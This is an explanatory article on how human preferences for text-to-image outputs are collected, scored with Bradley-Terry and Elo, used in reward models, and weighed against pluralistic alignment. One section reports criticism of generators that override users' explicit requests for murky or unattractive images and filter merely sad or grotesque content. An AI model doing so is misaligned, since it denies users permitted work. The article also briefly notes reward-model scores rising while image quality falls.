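# Pluralistic and averaged human preferences in AI alignment and image-model evaluation

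## How human judgements of images become scores

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Most prompts have no single right picture, so developers rely on people's judgements to tell whether a generator has improved. They show someone two or more images for the same prompt and record which one the person likes best. These records are called preference data, and the people who supply them are called annotators, whether they are paid or vote for fun. Developers use preference data both to train generators and to rank them, usually by reducing the judgements to one number per image or per generator. They use this number, an averaged preference, to represent everyone and treat the differences between people as noise.

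Researchers who work on pluralistic alignment object to averaging preferences because people's tastes and values really differ, and they try to build AI systems that can represent or serve more than one set of them. How much this matters for images depends on what is lost in averaging, which depends on how clicks become published scores.

### Choices, rankings and ratings

The prompt "A panda bear as a mad scientist" comes from Pick-a-Pic, a web app that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built to collect preferences from people who make images for their own purposes. Suppose image A is a moody, beautifully lit panda with no laboratory, and image B is flatter but includes a white coat and bubbling flasks.

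In a pairwise choice, the annotator sees two images, A and B, and picks one. Users of Pick-a-Pic could also declare a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one and asked again, until the user changed the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues had also tried showing four images at a time, and two images without ties, but two images with ties gave the best agreement between people and kept users most engaged. They stored a vote for A as [1, 0], a vote for B as [0, 1] and a tie as [0.5, 0.5]. These records don't show why a user chose A, or whether the user noticed the missing flasks.

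Ranking requires more of the annotator, who puts several panda images in order from best to worst. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had annotators rank between four and nine images per prompt and then split each ranking into pairs. This produces a lot of data from few rankings, since an ordering of four images contains six pairs and an ordering of nine contains 36. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, got 645,090 comparisons from 107,515 rankings of four images each. But the six pairs from one ranking are not six separate judgements, because somebody who ranks A above C and C above B cannot also prefer B to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people who see the pairs one at a time do sometimes give circular preferences like these, typically because a different feature of the images decides each comparison.

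With a rating scale, annotators give each image a number. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, asked annotators to rate images from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality. Panda A might get 5 for aesthetics and 2 for its match with the prompt, while panda B gets 3 and 5. Unlike a simple choice between images, ratings can show how strongly someone prefers one, but Zhang and colleagues discarded most of that information. On each dimension, they gave the image with the higher rating a 1 and the other a 0, or gave both 0.5 if the ratings were equal, then averaged these scores over three annotators to get the final label. A 5 against a 4 therefore counted as much as a 5 against a 1. An advantage of this method is that one person's 3 may be another person's 4, and comparing ratings from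 the same person cancels that difference.

So all three formats tend to become pairs with a winner and a loser. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says pairs are popular because they are simple and fit naturally with probabilistic models of choice.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard model of this kind goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. It gives every image a score r, and the chance that image A wins against image B depends on the two scores:

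P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

When A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. The formula can also be solved for the score gap, which is the natural logarithm of the odds given by the win rate. If 60 of 100 people prefer panda A to panda B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41.

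Now suppose that 75 people out of 100 prefer a third panda, C, to panda B. The gap between their scores is ln 3, about 1.10, which puts C about 0.69 ahead of A. The model then predicts that C beats A two times in three, although nobody has compared them. This makes the method especially useful when there are thousands of images and few votes on each. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding ten to every score would not change any prediction, so a zero or negative score means nothing by itself.

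With real data, a computer finds the scores by maximum likelihood, adjusting them until the recorded votes are as probable as possible. Each vote adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the winner's predicted chance of winning under the current scores. If A's predicted chance of beating B is 60%, a vote for A adds a penalty of 0.51 and a vote for B adds 0.92. The computer looks for the scores with the lowest total penalty.

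*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions this requires. Preferences must not be circular, a single number must capture them, only the difference between two numbers may matter, and votes must be independent and unaffected by who the annotator is. The guide adds that real preferences often break these assumptions. Together, these assumptions mean that everyone shares one ranking and that a vote against it is noise. The formula reflects this, since r has a label for the image but none for the person.

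Two different crowds could produce the 60% for panda A. In one, everybody finds the images nearly equal, and each person would pick A about six times in ten if asked repeatedly. In the other, 60 people care about lighting and always pick A, while 40 care about the flasks and always pick B. The gap is 0.41 in both cases. Giving everyone panda A does little harm in the first crowd, but in the second it always gives 40 people the image they like less. A single vote from each person on one pair is not enough to tell the two crowds apart.

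Builders of image scores mostly accept averaging openly. Wu and colleagues grant that human preferences are diverse, but argue that the average of many people "can reflect humans' general tendency". In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) replace each image's single score with a bell curve, so that a contested image can have a wider curve instead of a falsely precise number. They describe the variation this captures as annotators' uncertainty or errors. The width is still a property of the image, so if annotators judging a panda picture split cleanly between those who care about lighting and those who care about flasks, the curve would be wider but wouldn't show the two groups.

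### Agreement between annotators

Inter-rater reliability measures how much the annotators behind an averaged score agree beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of chance. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs of panda images and choose the same image in 75 of them. If each picks the left-hand image half the time, they would agree on about 50 pairs by chance. They agreed on 25 more out of a possible 50, so their reliability is 0.5. Statisticians call this measure kappa and write it as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

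Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer dominates. If two annotators check pictures for deformed paws and each answers "none" 90% of the time, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 85% then gives a reliability of only 0.17.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared an automatic classifier's labels with human ones. Two of them sorted 400 prompts into three groups by how much freedom the wording left the generator. Their labels matched the classifier's on 311 prompts, or 77.8%. The expected agreement by chance was about 34%, which gives a kappa of 0.66.

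Papers on image preferences often report only the raw percentage of agreement between annotators. Two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time in the data of Xu and colleagues and 78.1% of the time in those of Wu and colleagues. If chance agreement on a two-way choice is one half, those figures correspond to reliabilities of roughly 0.31 and 0.56. The difference does not show that the second group of annotators was better, because a dataset with many pairs of clearly unequal quality will produce high agreement whoever judges it. When Wu and colleagues broke their figure down by which two generators had made the images, agreement ranged from 61.6% to 93.1%, and it was higher where one generator was plainly worse than where the two were close in quality.

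### Reward models and their uses

Votes alone can score only the images that people have voted on. To score new images, researchers use a reward model, a neural network that learns from preference data to predict how much people will like an image for a given prompt. Kirstain and colleagues built theirs, PickScore, on CLIP, an existing network that turns texts and images into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a fitting caption. PickScore multiplies the prompt's list by the image's list to get one score. Training adjusts the network so that the scores of two images, put through the equivalent of the Bradley-Terry formula, match users' clicks as closely as possible. The resulting score is a proxy based on comparisons, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against treating it as an absolute measure.

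The simplest use of a reward model is to generate many images and keep the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues did this with PickScore, making 100 images for each of 100 prompts by varying the random starting noise and adding stock phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. Human judges preferred the top-scoring image to an ordinary image from the same generator 71.4% of the time.

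A reward model can also grade image generators. Ma and colleagues ran 11 generators on 12,000 prompts, scored all 132,000 images with HPSv3 and published each generator's average score. Kolors came first with 10.55 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 last with −0.24. No one voted on those images to produce the averages, although they look like poll results.

Aesthetic scores are also used, less visibly, to filter data. Wu and colleagues note that the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network trained on people's ratings of pictures, helped to clean Stable Diffusion's training data. Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to select photographs for their own preference dataset, keeping the top 10% in each category, 57,759 pictures in all. Their annotators never saw the lower-scoring photographs, so the averaged taste behind the older score limited what the newer scoring model could learn.

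Finally, developers train generators to produce images that score well. Most image generators work by diffusion: they start from random noise and remove it step by step. Xu and colleagues found that, in a 40-step process, their reward model could tell good images from bad ones after about 30 steps. Their method stops at a random late step, scores the predicted final image, and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score. Other developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the winning and losing images. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the makers of Stable Diffusion 3 did this. The loss function in this method still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so it also assumes a shared ranking.

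The main image reward models are LAION-Aesthetics (2022), ImageReward (April 2023), PickScore (May 2023), HPSv2 (June 2023), MPS (May 2024) and HPSv3 (August 2025). The older ones are still used. In 2026, Ban and colleagues trained generators against PickScore, compared their results with a recipe that combines PickScore and HPSv2, and listed ImageReward, HPSv3 and the LAION predictor among the field's other rewards. They do not mention MPS, which is weak evidence that it has fallen out of use. Older data is still used too. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) draws on the original Pick-a-Pic votes, which carry an anonymous label for each user and so allow researchers to study people individually.

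### Elo ratings on a leaderboard

A leaderboard ranks generators by the votes of people who compare their images. On Arena, the best-known site of this kind, a visitor sees two outputs for the same prompt and votes before learning which models made them. The research group LMSYS launched the site for chatbots in May 2023 and reported the results as Elo ratings in *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

Arpad Elo devised his system for chess. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was a surprise. The final ratings depend somewhat on the order of the games, which makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but not for a fixed image model. When Kirstain and colleagues computed Elo ratings from 14,000 user choices, they repeated the calculation 50 times with the votes in shuffled order. Arena switched to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023, according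 to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a rival leaderboard that also fits all its votes at once with Bradley-Terry and reports the result on an Elo scale, so "Elo" on these sites refers to the units, not to Elo's procedure.

In those units the formula becomes P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R is the rating. This is the same curve as before, rescaled so that one Bradley-Terry unit equals about 174 points. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.41 units, or about 70 points.

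| Win rate | Bradley-Terry gap | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 |

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) advertised a gain of 79 points over the previous version, which converts to a predicted win rate of 61%. Voters would still choose the older model's image in about four comparisons out of ten. Gaps at the top of the table can be tiny. In the art category of Arena (2026) on 29 November, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led with 1,422 points and the runner-up had 1,418, so the leader should win 50.6% of comparisons between the two.

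The ratings have no fixed zero, for the same reason that Bradley-Terry scores have none. Artificial Analysis sets the model FLUX.2 [dev] at 1,000 and rates other models relative to it. Arena rated the same model at about 1,133 in September 2026, but the difference between the two figures does not reflect anything about its images.

Ban and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that runs Arena, went through the whole process with that model. They trained a reward model on about five million pairwise votes from the site and used it to train FLUX.2 [dev]. The new version scored 69 points higher on the leaderboard than the original, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 60% against it. The gain also depended on separate checks of whether each image contained what the prompt asked for. The researchers added these because, when they optimised only for the reward model's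 score, that score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. Arena's visitors supplied both the votes that trained the reward model and the votes that produced the final rating, so the 69 points measure improvement as judged by the same crowd whose preferences the generator was trained to satisfy.

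## Deciding whose preference the score should stand for

When Ban and colleagues retrained FLUX.2 [dev], Arena's visitors decided what counted as an improvement, and a different crowd might have rewarded different changes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on text models, separates two decisions a developer has to make. The first is whose judgements define success, which could be everybody's, one country's or a smaller group's. The second is what the model should do when those people disagree.

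The main alternatives to averaging everyone's judgements are pluralism and training for one chosen taste, which the image-tool company Krea has argued for.

### The case for an average

Suppose someone types only "A panda bear as a mad scientist". The generator has to fill in the lighting, style and pose. A developer who knows nothing about this person does well to go with what most people like.

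The original Human Preference Score, the predecessor of HPSv2, also had a practical purpose. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) wanted to fix "awkward combinations of limbs and facial expressions", which forced users to search through batches of images for a usable one. The automatic measures available as an alternative to an averaged preference took no account of what anyone preferred, and they missed this problem. The Inception Score, which relies on a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, was nearly the same for images that users had chosen (16.27) and images they had passed over (16.23). Wu and colleagues concluded that human preference was "a missing dimension of image quality".

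Much of what people want from an image is also uncontroversial. Most people want hands to have five fingers and want the things they asked for to be in the picture. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) gives examples in which annotators chose the image that followed the prompt more faithfully. In one pair, only the chosen image included the girl Alice, and in another, the chosen image had the two requested portals while the other had one. A few selected pairs can't show how often this happens, but the paper also found that generators that were better at matching text to images tended to score higher on human-preference metrics.

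Data from the original Human Preference Score show roughly how much people's tastes overlap. Wu and colleagues collected 25,205 choices by 2,659 users of a Discord chat server, where a bot usually offered four images for a prompt and the user picked one to refine. Other people guessed the user's pick correctly 42.0% of the time, and a classifier trained on the choices reached 43.5%, compared with 26.1% for random guessing. People therefore share some taste, and a machine can learn it, but this shared taste leaves more than half of the picks unexplained. Some of the misses are probably cases where the user could easily have picked another image, and the figures do not separate these from real differences in taste.

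Averaging also reduces mistakes. If one image in a pair really is better and each annotator independently picks it 65% of the time, a majority of nine annotators will be right about 83% of the time. Xu and colleagues pooled judgments this way when they defined an "annotator ensemble", which chooses the image most people consider better. Wu and colleagues had ten people rank each group of images in the HPSv2 test set, partly to make the evaluation more stable. But the calculation assumes that there is a right answer. Where there is none, a majority vote discards the minority's taste along with people's careless mistakes.

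Wu and colleagues also wanted HPSv2 to compare generators fairly. They took many of their prompts from DiffusionDB, a database of user-written prompts, in which about 15.0% of prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% contain the word "artstation", after a website for artists. Even a good generator would do badly on such prompts if it had never seen those words in training. Some prompts also combined contradictory styles, which could confuse annotators. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts and remove most of the style words. One user had asked for the goddess Isis as high fantasy and as a Renaissance oil painting, in the manner of two named artists. ChatGPT reduced this to a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess. The rewriting makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes what that user had said about taste.

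Training a generator on average preferences can also serve some users less well than others. Wu, Sun and their co-authors added the words "Weird image." to the captions of images with low preference scores, trained Stable Diffusion on them, and then used the same words to steer the model away from such images. This helps users who keep getting mangled hands but is less helpful to those who want strange images.

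### Three forms of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue for pluralism on practical grounds, because one general-purpose system now serves people with very different aims and because developers can't offer customisation without knowing what people might want to customise. They also regard room for competing values as good in itself. They work mainly with language models but say their definitions extend to images. They describe three ways a model can be pluralistic.

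An Overton-pluralistic model returns every reasonable answer to a query x, a set that Sorensen and colleagues write as W(x). They distinguish a reasonable answer, which is backed by inconclusive evidence or by a large part of the population, from a correct one, which someone can verify or nearly everyone accepts. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. For the panda prompt, the model might return a grid with a moody cinematic panda, a brightly lit one among its flasks and an ink drawing. A grid of four moody pandas would leave out reasonable answers, and a brown bear would not belong in W(x).

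To find the window, a developer could survey people, group their answers into clusters and keep each cluster that has enough support. If the threshold for support is too low, a view that almost nobody holds gets equal space, which in text produces false balance.

Text models can cover several views more easily than image models because one long answer can describe them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Overton pluralism may therefore fit existing alignment methods. Earlier researchers used a summarising model to help combine the outputs of several community-specific models, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to cover the range by itself. An image model would usually need to return several pictures, because a panda that is half moody and half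 brightly lit is a compromise between two tastes.

Under steerable pluralism, the model receives a query and an attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, and its answer must faithfully reflect that attribute. A user who asks for the panda "as a clear educational poster" should get visible flasks even if most people prefer moody lighting. *Reflections and New Directions* counts personalisation as steerable pluralism too, so the attribute could also come from a record of the user's past likes. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes encourage stereotypes. For example, a model steered towards "Japanese taste" might produce anime pandas for Japanese users who dislike anime. Someone also has to decide which attributes the model should refuse.

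In distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. For the earlier crowd, in which 60 people always pick the moody panda and 40 always pick the one with flasks, the model should produce the moody panda for about 60% of requests and the one with flasks for the rest. This can serve the same 100 people worse than the average does, even though it sounds like the fairest of the three.

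| Target | What the generator returns | People who get the panda they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The moody panda every time | 60 |
| Overton | Both pandas, for the user to choose between | 100 |
| Steerable | The panda that fits the user's stated taste | 100, if everyone states it |
| Distributional | The moody panda in 60% of requests, the flasks in 40% | 52 on average |

The last figure is low because the generator has no information about who is asking. It gives the right panda to 60% of the larger group, or 36 people, and to 40% of the smaller group, or 16. Matching the spread makes more sense when the purpose is to represent a population. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using it to simulate groups of people, try out survey questions and study culture. A researcher who asks for 1,000 pictures of "a wedding" to study how people imagine one would learn little from 1,000 versions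 of the most popular wedding. Even for these uses, matching the spread has the drawback of reproducing the population's harmful answers in proportion.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether existing alignment methods reduce this kind of variety. They gave language models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys, before and after alignment training, and compared the distribution of the models' answers with that of people's answers. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. Google's Gemma 7B was 0.36 from Americans' answers before alignment and 0.52 after, while American and Japanese answers were 0.26 apart. All the model families tested moved away from people's answers, though GPT-3 sometimes moved by only 0.01. These results concern opinions in text, so they are a reason to check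 image models for narrowing but don't show that it happens there.

### One deliberately chosen taste

On 31 July 2025, Krea released FLUX.1 Krea, an image model anyone could download, which it had made with Black Forest Labs, the developer of the FLUX generators. In presenting the model, Krea argued against averaging aesthetic preferences. It said that anatomy, legible text and following the prompt have an objective truth and benefit from a larger, more varied dataset, but that for aesthetics, mixing people's tastes does harm. Krea gave the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. It said a developer could easily train a model to please either one, but the merged preferences are "not biased enough to make either party happy".

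Krea therefore trained its model towards an aesthetic it chose itself. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the team got better results from fewer than a million carefully selected images than from larger collections of mixed quality. The team blamed public preference datasets for the symmetrical compositions, soft textures and blandness that people associate with the "AI look". Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* called the model "opinionated" and promised more diverse images. Both descriptions can be true, because a developer with a definite taste may dislike the polished look that other models share.

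This argument applies best when training on mixed preferences leads to a compromise. With only two panda images to choose from, averaging selects the majority's favourite, which is not bland to the people who like it. The result is bland when there is a third image that few people love and few dislike. Choosing one taste avoids that image, but it doesn't help someone who likes minimalist drawings if the developer has chosen fashion photography. That person needs another model, so the variety has to come from having different models available.

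By 2026, Krea had moved towards variety within one model. Introducing Krea 2, Krea (2026) complained that most models produce something "polished, safe, and nice" when the user cares about style. In a walkthrough of the model, Krea distinguished what should be in an image from how it should look, and said that most models already handle the first well. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe a model that covers many styles and lets users choose between them. Users can supply reference images, set how strongly each influences the result, and mix several.

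Keeping that range required choices throughout training. Lee and colleagues used aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor images from the initial training data, because an automatic filter may reject blur that a photographer intended. They also excluded AI-generated images at that stage. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Lee called the look of these images unusually sticky, because a model trained on them can reproduce the recognisable look of the model that made them.

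The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from Krea 2's prompt expander, a language model that turns a short prompt into a detailed description. Lee and colleagues did not want it "to impose a house style", but found that an expander trained for high image scores can settle on one safe style for everything. They added a reward for visual variety among images made from the same prompt. When they reduced this reward's weight too far, the images quickly became less varied again.

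Krea 2 still reflects a taste its makers chose. They fine-tuned it on a small, hand-picked set of images that they considered highly aesthetic, and people working in-house supplied the preference judgements. They also trained separate versions for different visual domains and merged them, but the gains shrank later in training as improvements in one version began to conflict with those in another. That fits Krea's earlier warning about mixing, although these conflicts were between kinds of image and not necessarily between people. Krea also released a less processed version, Krea 2 RAW, for developers who want to train it towards their own taste.

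### When a request conflicts with general taste

None of these targets settles what a system should do when a user explicitly asks for something most people would find ugly. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, argue that the request should come first. They accept that a population has an average taste, though "merely in a statistical sense", and that a system may reasonably follow it by default, but they object to a default that overrides instructions. In their experiments, some preference models scored a polished image above one that better matched a prompt asking for murk or distortion.

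Guo and colleagues summarise their position as "Instruction fidelity should take priority over generalized aesthetic preference." They regard an image generator as a creative tool, an extension of what its user is trying to do. Suppose a campaigner wants the panda scientist in muddy colours and harsh shadow for a poster against animal testing. A prettier panda might suit the abstract average person behind a preference score, but it would defeat the purpose of the real person using the tool. Guo and colleagues also point out that artists have long used ugliness deliberately, as the Dadaists did in response to the First World War.

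Guo and colleagues also worry about how people's tastes will change over time. Borrowing the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term "value capture", they compare an aesthetic score to a step count or a grade average, a simple number that comes to replace the richer thing people cared about. Their conference poster describes two feedback loops. In one, a user who asks for a blurry or sorrowful image and receives a polished one may learn to stop asking. In the other, polished images spread online and shape what the next annotators prefer. They call this "reversed alignment" because people adapt to the model. The mechanism is plausible, but their experiments tested generators and preference scores and did not follow users to see whether users' tastes changed.

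In response to the argument that alignment keeps users safe, Guo and colleagues agree that a generator should refuse content that directly harms, targets or endangers people. But they say developers confuse such content with images that are merely sad, grotesque or disorderly, and they think filtering those images protects the company's reputation. The distinction is easy to apply to muddy colours but much harder with a picture of a despairing person with a blade, which might be a serious work about self-harm or an encouragement to it. Their argument does show that a low beauty score is not evidence for either reading.

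Another reply to Guo and colleagues is that their unusual prompts describe technical faults, and that pleasing the majority is a sensible design choice. They answer that, of the qualities they varied, only clarity could count as a technical matter, and that photographers use even blur for effect, so a photo editor that refused to blur anything would seem absurd. They also reject sacrificing a minority's experience to please the majority. Their most persuasive answer is that this sacrifice may be unnecessary, since Google's Nano Banana did well on both conventional and deliberately unattractive images. If one model can do both, it can fulfil the campaigner's request without taking anything away from people who want a pretty panda.

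Both sides therefore disagree less than it first appears, since both allow a popular default where the prompt gives no guidance. The difficult cases are prompts that give only a little. "A sad panda" clearly rules out a grin but leaves open whether the user wants gentle melancholy or despair. Guo and colleagues propose a control that would let users settle such cases by weakening the aesthetic default or switching it off.

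### Matching the target to the use

For a default product, the average preference is a good starting point, as long as it is taken over the people who use the product and is used only for what the prompt leaves open. Where those people split into clear groups, a grid of different images takes more computation but keeps the smaller group's preferences from always being overridden.

In a safety test, an average rating can hide harm to a minority. If 90 people find an image harmless and ten find it threatening, the average will look fine. Sorensen and colleagues propose "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks, which record or estimate each juror's judgement separately before combining the judgements by a stated rule. The rule can be a plain average, or it can count only the juror who fares worst. Counting only the worst-off juror gives every juror a veto, so a tester might instead set a limit for each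 affected group. Under any of these rules, the tester should ask jurors whether the image is harmful, not whether they like it.

Steerable pluralism suits a creative tool best, since its users usually have something in mind and can describe it or show an example. A developer's chosen taste can still be a good starting point, as long as users can override it.

A public ranking should name the population whose votes it counts, and preferably show more than one result. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reporting each objective separately and putting a model at the top if no other model beats it on one objective while at least matching it on the rest. If one generator leads on lighting and another on following the prompt, both can be at the top. Readers who want a single winner can then choose their own weights for the objectives.

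## Choosing the annotators: how many, which people, and how many ratings per image

After deciding which population a score should represent, a developer still has to find annotators who represent it. Papers tend to emphasize their total number of votes, but a reader can't tell from "798,090 choices" how many people made them, whether those people resemble the eventual users, or whether more than one of them saw the same image.

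The number of annotators limits how closely a pool can match the population. Suppose 30% of users prefer the panda with its flasks and 70% prefer the moody one. In a random pool of 50 annotators, the share who prefer the flasks will usually fall between 17% and 43%. If it is 20%, collecting another million votes from the same 50 people will only make the estimate of that 20% more precise.

The mix of people matters because few annotator pools are random samples. A developer who recruits on a forum for digital artists could sign up thousands of people and still learn only what digital artists like. Replication, the number of different people who judge the same item, determines whether the ratings can reveal disagreement. If only one person judges each pair of panda images, a vote for the one with flasks could reflect the preference of a large minority, the preference of a tiny one, or a misclick.

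### The main datasets compared

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAMELA, a dataset in which about 200 people rated 5,077 generated images, and compares it with earlier datasets. The comparison is a useful start, but its figures for ratings per image can include several ratings from the same person. It lists about two ratings per image for Pick-a-Pic, but that app kept each winning image on screen, so one person could vote on it several times. *PAL* (2024), a paper on modelling groups of people with different tastes, found that only 12,487 pairs in the Pick-a-Pic training data, about 2%, had been labelled by more than one user.

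Maerten and colleagues also give about two for the MPS data, although Zhang and colleagues had three annotators judge every pair. They list 98,807 ratings for HPD v1, the data behind the original Human Preference Score, but that is the number of images, not the number of choices users made. The table below instead gives the number of different people who rated each item.

| Dataset | Annotators | Who they were | Different people per item |
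|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 (2023) | 2,659 | Users of a Discord server | 1 |
| ImageRewardDB (2023) | Not listed | Contract workers | Usually 1 |
| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | 4,375 | Web app users who came through social media | 1 for about 98% of pairs |
| HPD v2 (2023) | 50, plus 7 checkers | Contractors, mostly aged 25 to 35 | 1 in training, 10 in the test set |
| MPS data (2024) | 170, plus 28 inspectors | A crowdsourced team | 3 |
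| PAMELA (2026) | 205 | Users of a rating platform | 15 |

The datasets with the most annotators have the fewest ratings per image. Internet volunteers are plentiful, but each one types a different prompt and so sees different images. An employer can easily assign the same images to several people on a hired team, but each extra person costs money to recruit and train.

For the training set of HPD v2, the data behind HPSv2, 50 labellers ranked 107,515 groups of images. If they shared the work evenly, each ranked about 2,150 groups, so one person's dislike of dark pictures would affect 2% of the data. Wu and colleagues are unusually open about who these people were. Including the checkers, there were 32 women and 25 men, and only seven of the 57 were 35 or older. They also report education and type of employment, but not nationality. They describe the team as average people without training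 in art, although they label the same annotators "expert" when comparing HPD v2 with other datasets. They describe ImageRewardDB's annotators only as "expert", without saying how many there were, and so do Maerten and colleagues.

### How unevenly Pick-a-Pic's users contributed

Pick-a-Pic has more annotators than any other dataset in the table, and they made an average of 133 judgements each, though few users were close to that average. Kirstain and colleagues limited users to 1,000 interactions but raised the limit from time to time, so enthusiasts could continue. For one of its experiments, *PAL* selected some of the heaviest users. These users, at most 100 people, had supplied 116,031 training pairs that were not ties, about 20% of all training pairs.

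Figures in a second paper, *Personalize at Test Time*, suggest that the busiest 14% of users gave roughly half of the data, and perhaps more. The paper selected the 631 users with the most preference pairs, and the least active of them had given no more than 70. The other 3,744 users therefore gave at most 70 each, or about 262,000 pairs in total, which is roughly half of the data.

Statisticians measure this kind of imbalance with an effective sample size, the number of equally active people who would give an equally stable average. If user u made n_u judgements, the effective sample size is (Σ n_u)² / Σ n_u². If the 100 heavy users had all been equally active, and the remaining users had all been equally active at their own lower level, the 4,375 users would count as about 1,800. The true figure is lower because activity varied within each group.

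When training PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues gave less weight to examples whose prompt came up often. Wu and colleagues found that just 4.7% of the distinct prompts in the data occurred more than 50 times each, but these accounted for 34.9% of the examples. The weighting limits the influence of a user who stayed with one prompt for an hour, but not that of a user who typed a hundred different prompts. For validation and testing, Kirstain and colleagues took one example from each of 1,000 different users, so frequent users have more influence on the training data than on the evaluation.

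Pick-a-Pic's users have an advantage over hired annotators because they judge images made for their own prompts. A user who typed "A panda bear as a mad scientist" may have wanted a picture for a child's bedroom, which a contractor could not know. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict the users' choices, giving half a point when only the user or only the predictor called a tie. The predictors scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. A developer who replaces users with contractors gains control over the work but loses some of the users' knowledge of what they wanted.

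### What a majority vote does to a minority

With more annotators, a majority vote is less likely to reflect a minority's taste. Suppose again that 30% of people prefer image B, the panda with its flasks. With one random annotator, the label will be B 30% of the time. With three annotators, B needs at least two votes and gets them 21.6% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027 for all three votes, plus 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189 for exactly two). With 15 annotators, B needs at least eight votes and gets them only about 5% of the time.

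Suppose a reward model learns from thousands of pairs like this one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% to 30% preference corresponds to a 0.85 gap between the two images' scores. The table shows the gap the model would learn from majority labels. For a builder who keeps the vote counts, it also shows the typical error in estimating B's 30% share on a single pair.

| Annotators per pair | Chance that the majority label is B | Gap learned from majority labels | Typical error in B's share if counts are kept |
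|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0.85 | 46 points |
| 3 | 21.6% | 1.29 | 26 points |
| 5 | 16.3% | 1.64 | 20 points |
| 9 | 9.9% | 2.21 | 15 points |
| 15 | 5.0% | 2.94 | 12 points |

Recruiting more annotators therefore makes the data about the minority more accurate if the builder stores full counts, but more misleading if the builder stores only the winner. Full counts from 15 annotators give a much better estimate of how many people like the flasks. If only the winner is stored, the same 15 annotators make it look as if almost nobody does, and the learned gap is more than three times too large.

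HPD v2's use of a single annotator per training ranking keeps the minority's votes in the data at their full 30%, although nobody can tell these votes from mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' averaged labels also preserve the minority's share, since over many groups of three annotators they would average 0.3 for B on this pair.

### More images or more ratings per image

A developer with money for 3,000 votes could buy one vote on each of 3,000 prompts, or 15 votes on each of 200. The better choice depends on what the developer wants to learn.

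Take a comparison of two generators. Suppose the first wins 60% of votes on average, but its win rate varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, because it draws animals well and lettering badly. With N prompts and K votes on each, the variance of the estimated average is

0.04 / N + 0.20 / (N × K)

The 0.04 is the variance between prompts (0.2 squared), and the 0.20 is the average variance of a single vote around its own prompt's win rate. Because the total number of votes, N × K, is fixed, only the first term can change, and it shrinks as prompts are added. With 3,000 prompts and one vote each, the typical error is 0.9 percentage points. It rises to 1.0 with 1,000 prompts and three votes each, and to 1.6 with 200 prompts and 15 votes each. More prompts are therefore better than more votes per prompt for estimating an overall win rate or training a reward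 model to predict average taste. The calculation assumes that each vote comes from a different random person, so it understates the error when 50 people cast all the votes.

With one vote per prompt, however, the developer cannot tell which prompts divide people. Even 15 votes give only a rough answer. If the true share for B is 30%, the observed share could easily be anywhere from about 10% to about 50%, and estimating the true share to within ten points would take around 80 people. Testing whether a reward model recognises divisive images therefore requires many ratings per image for at least some of them.

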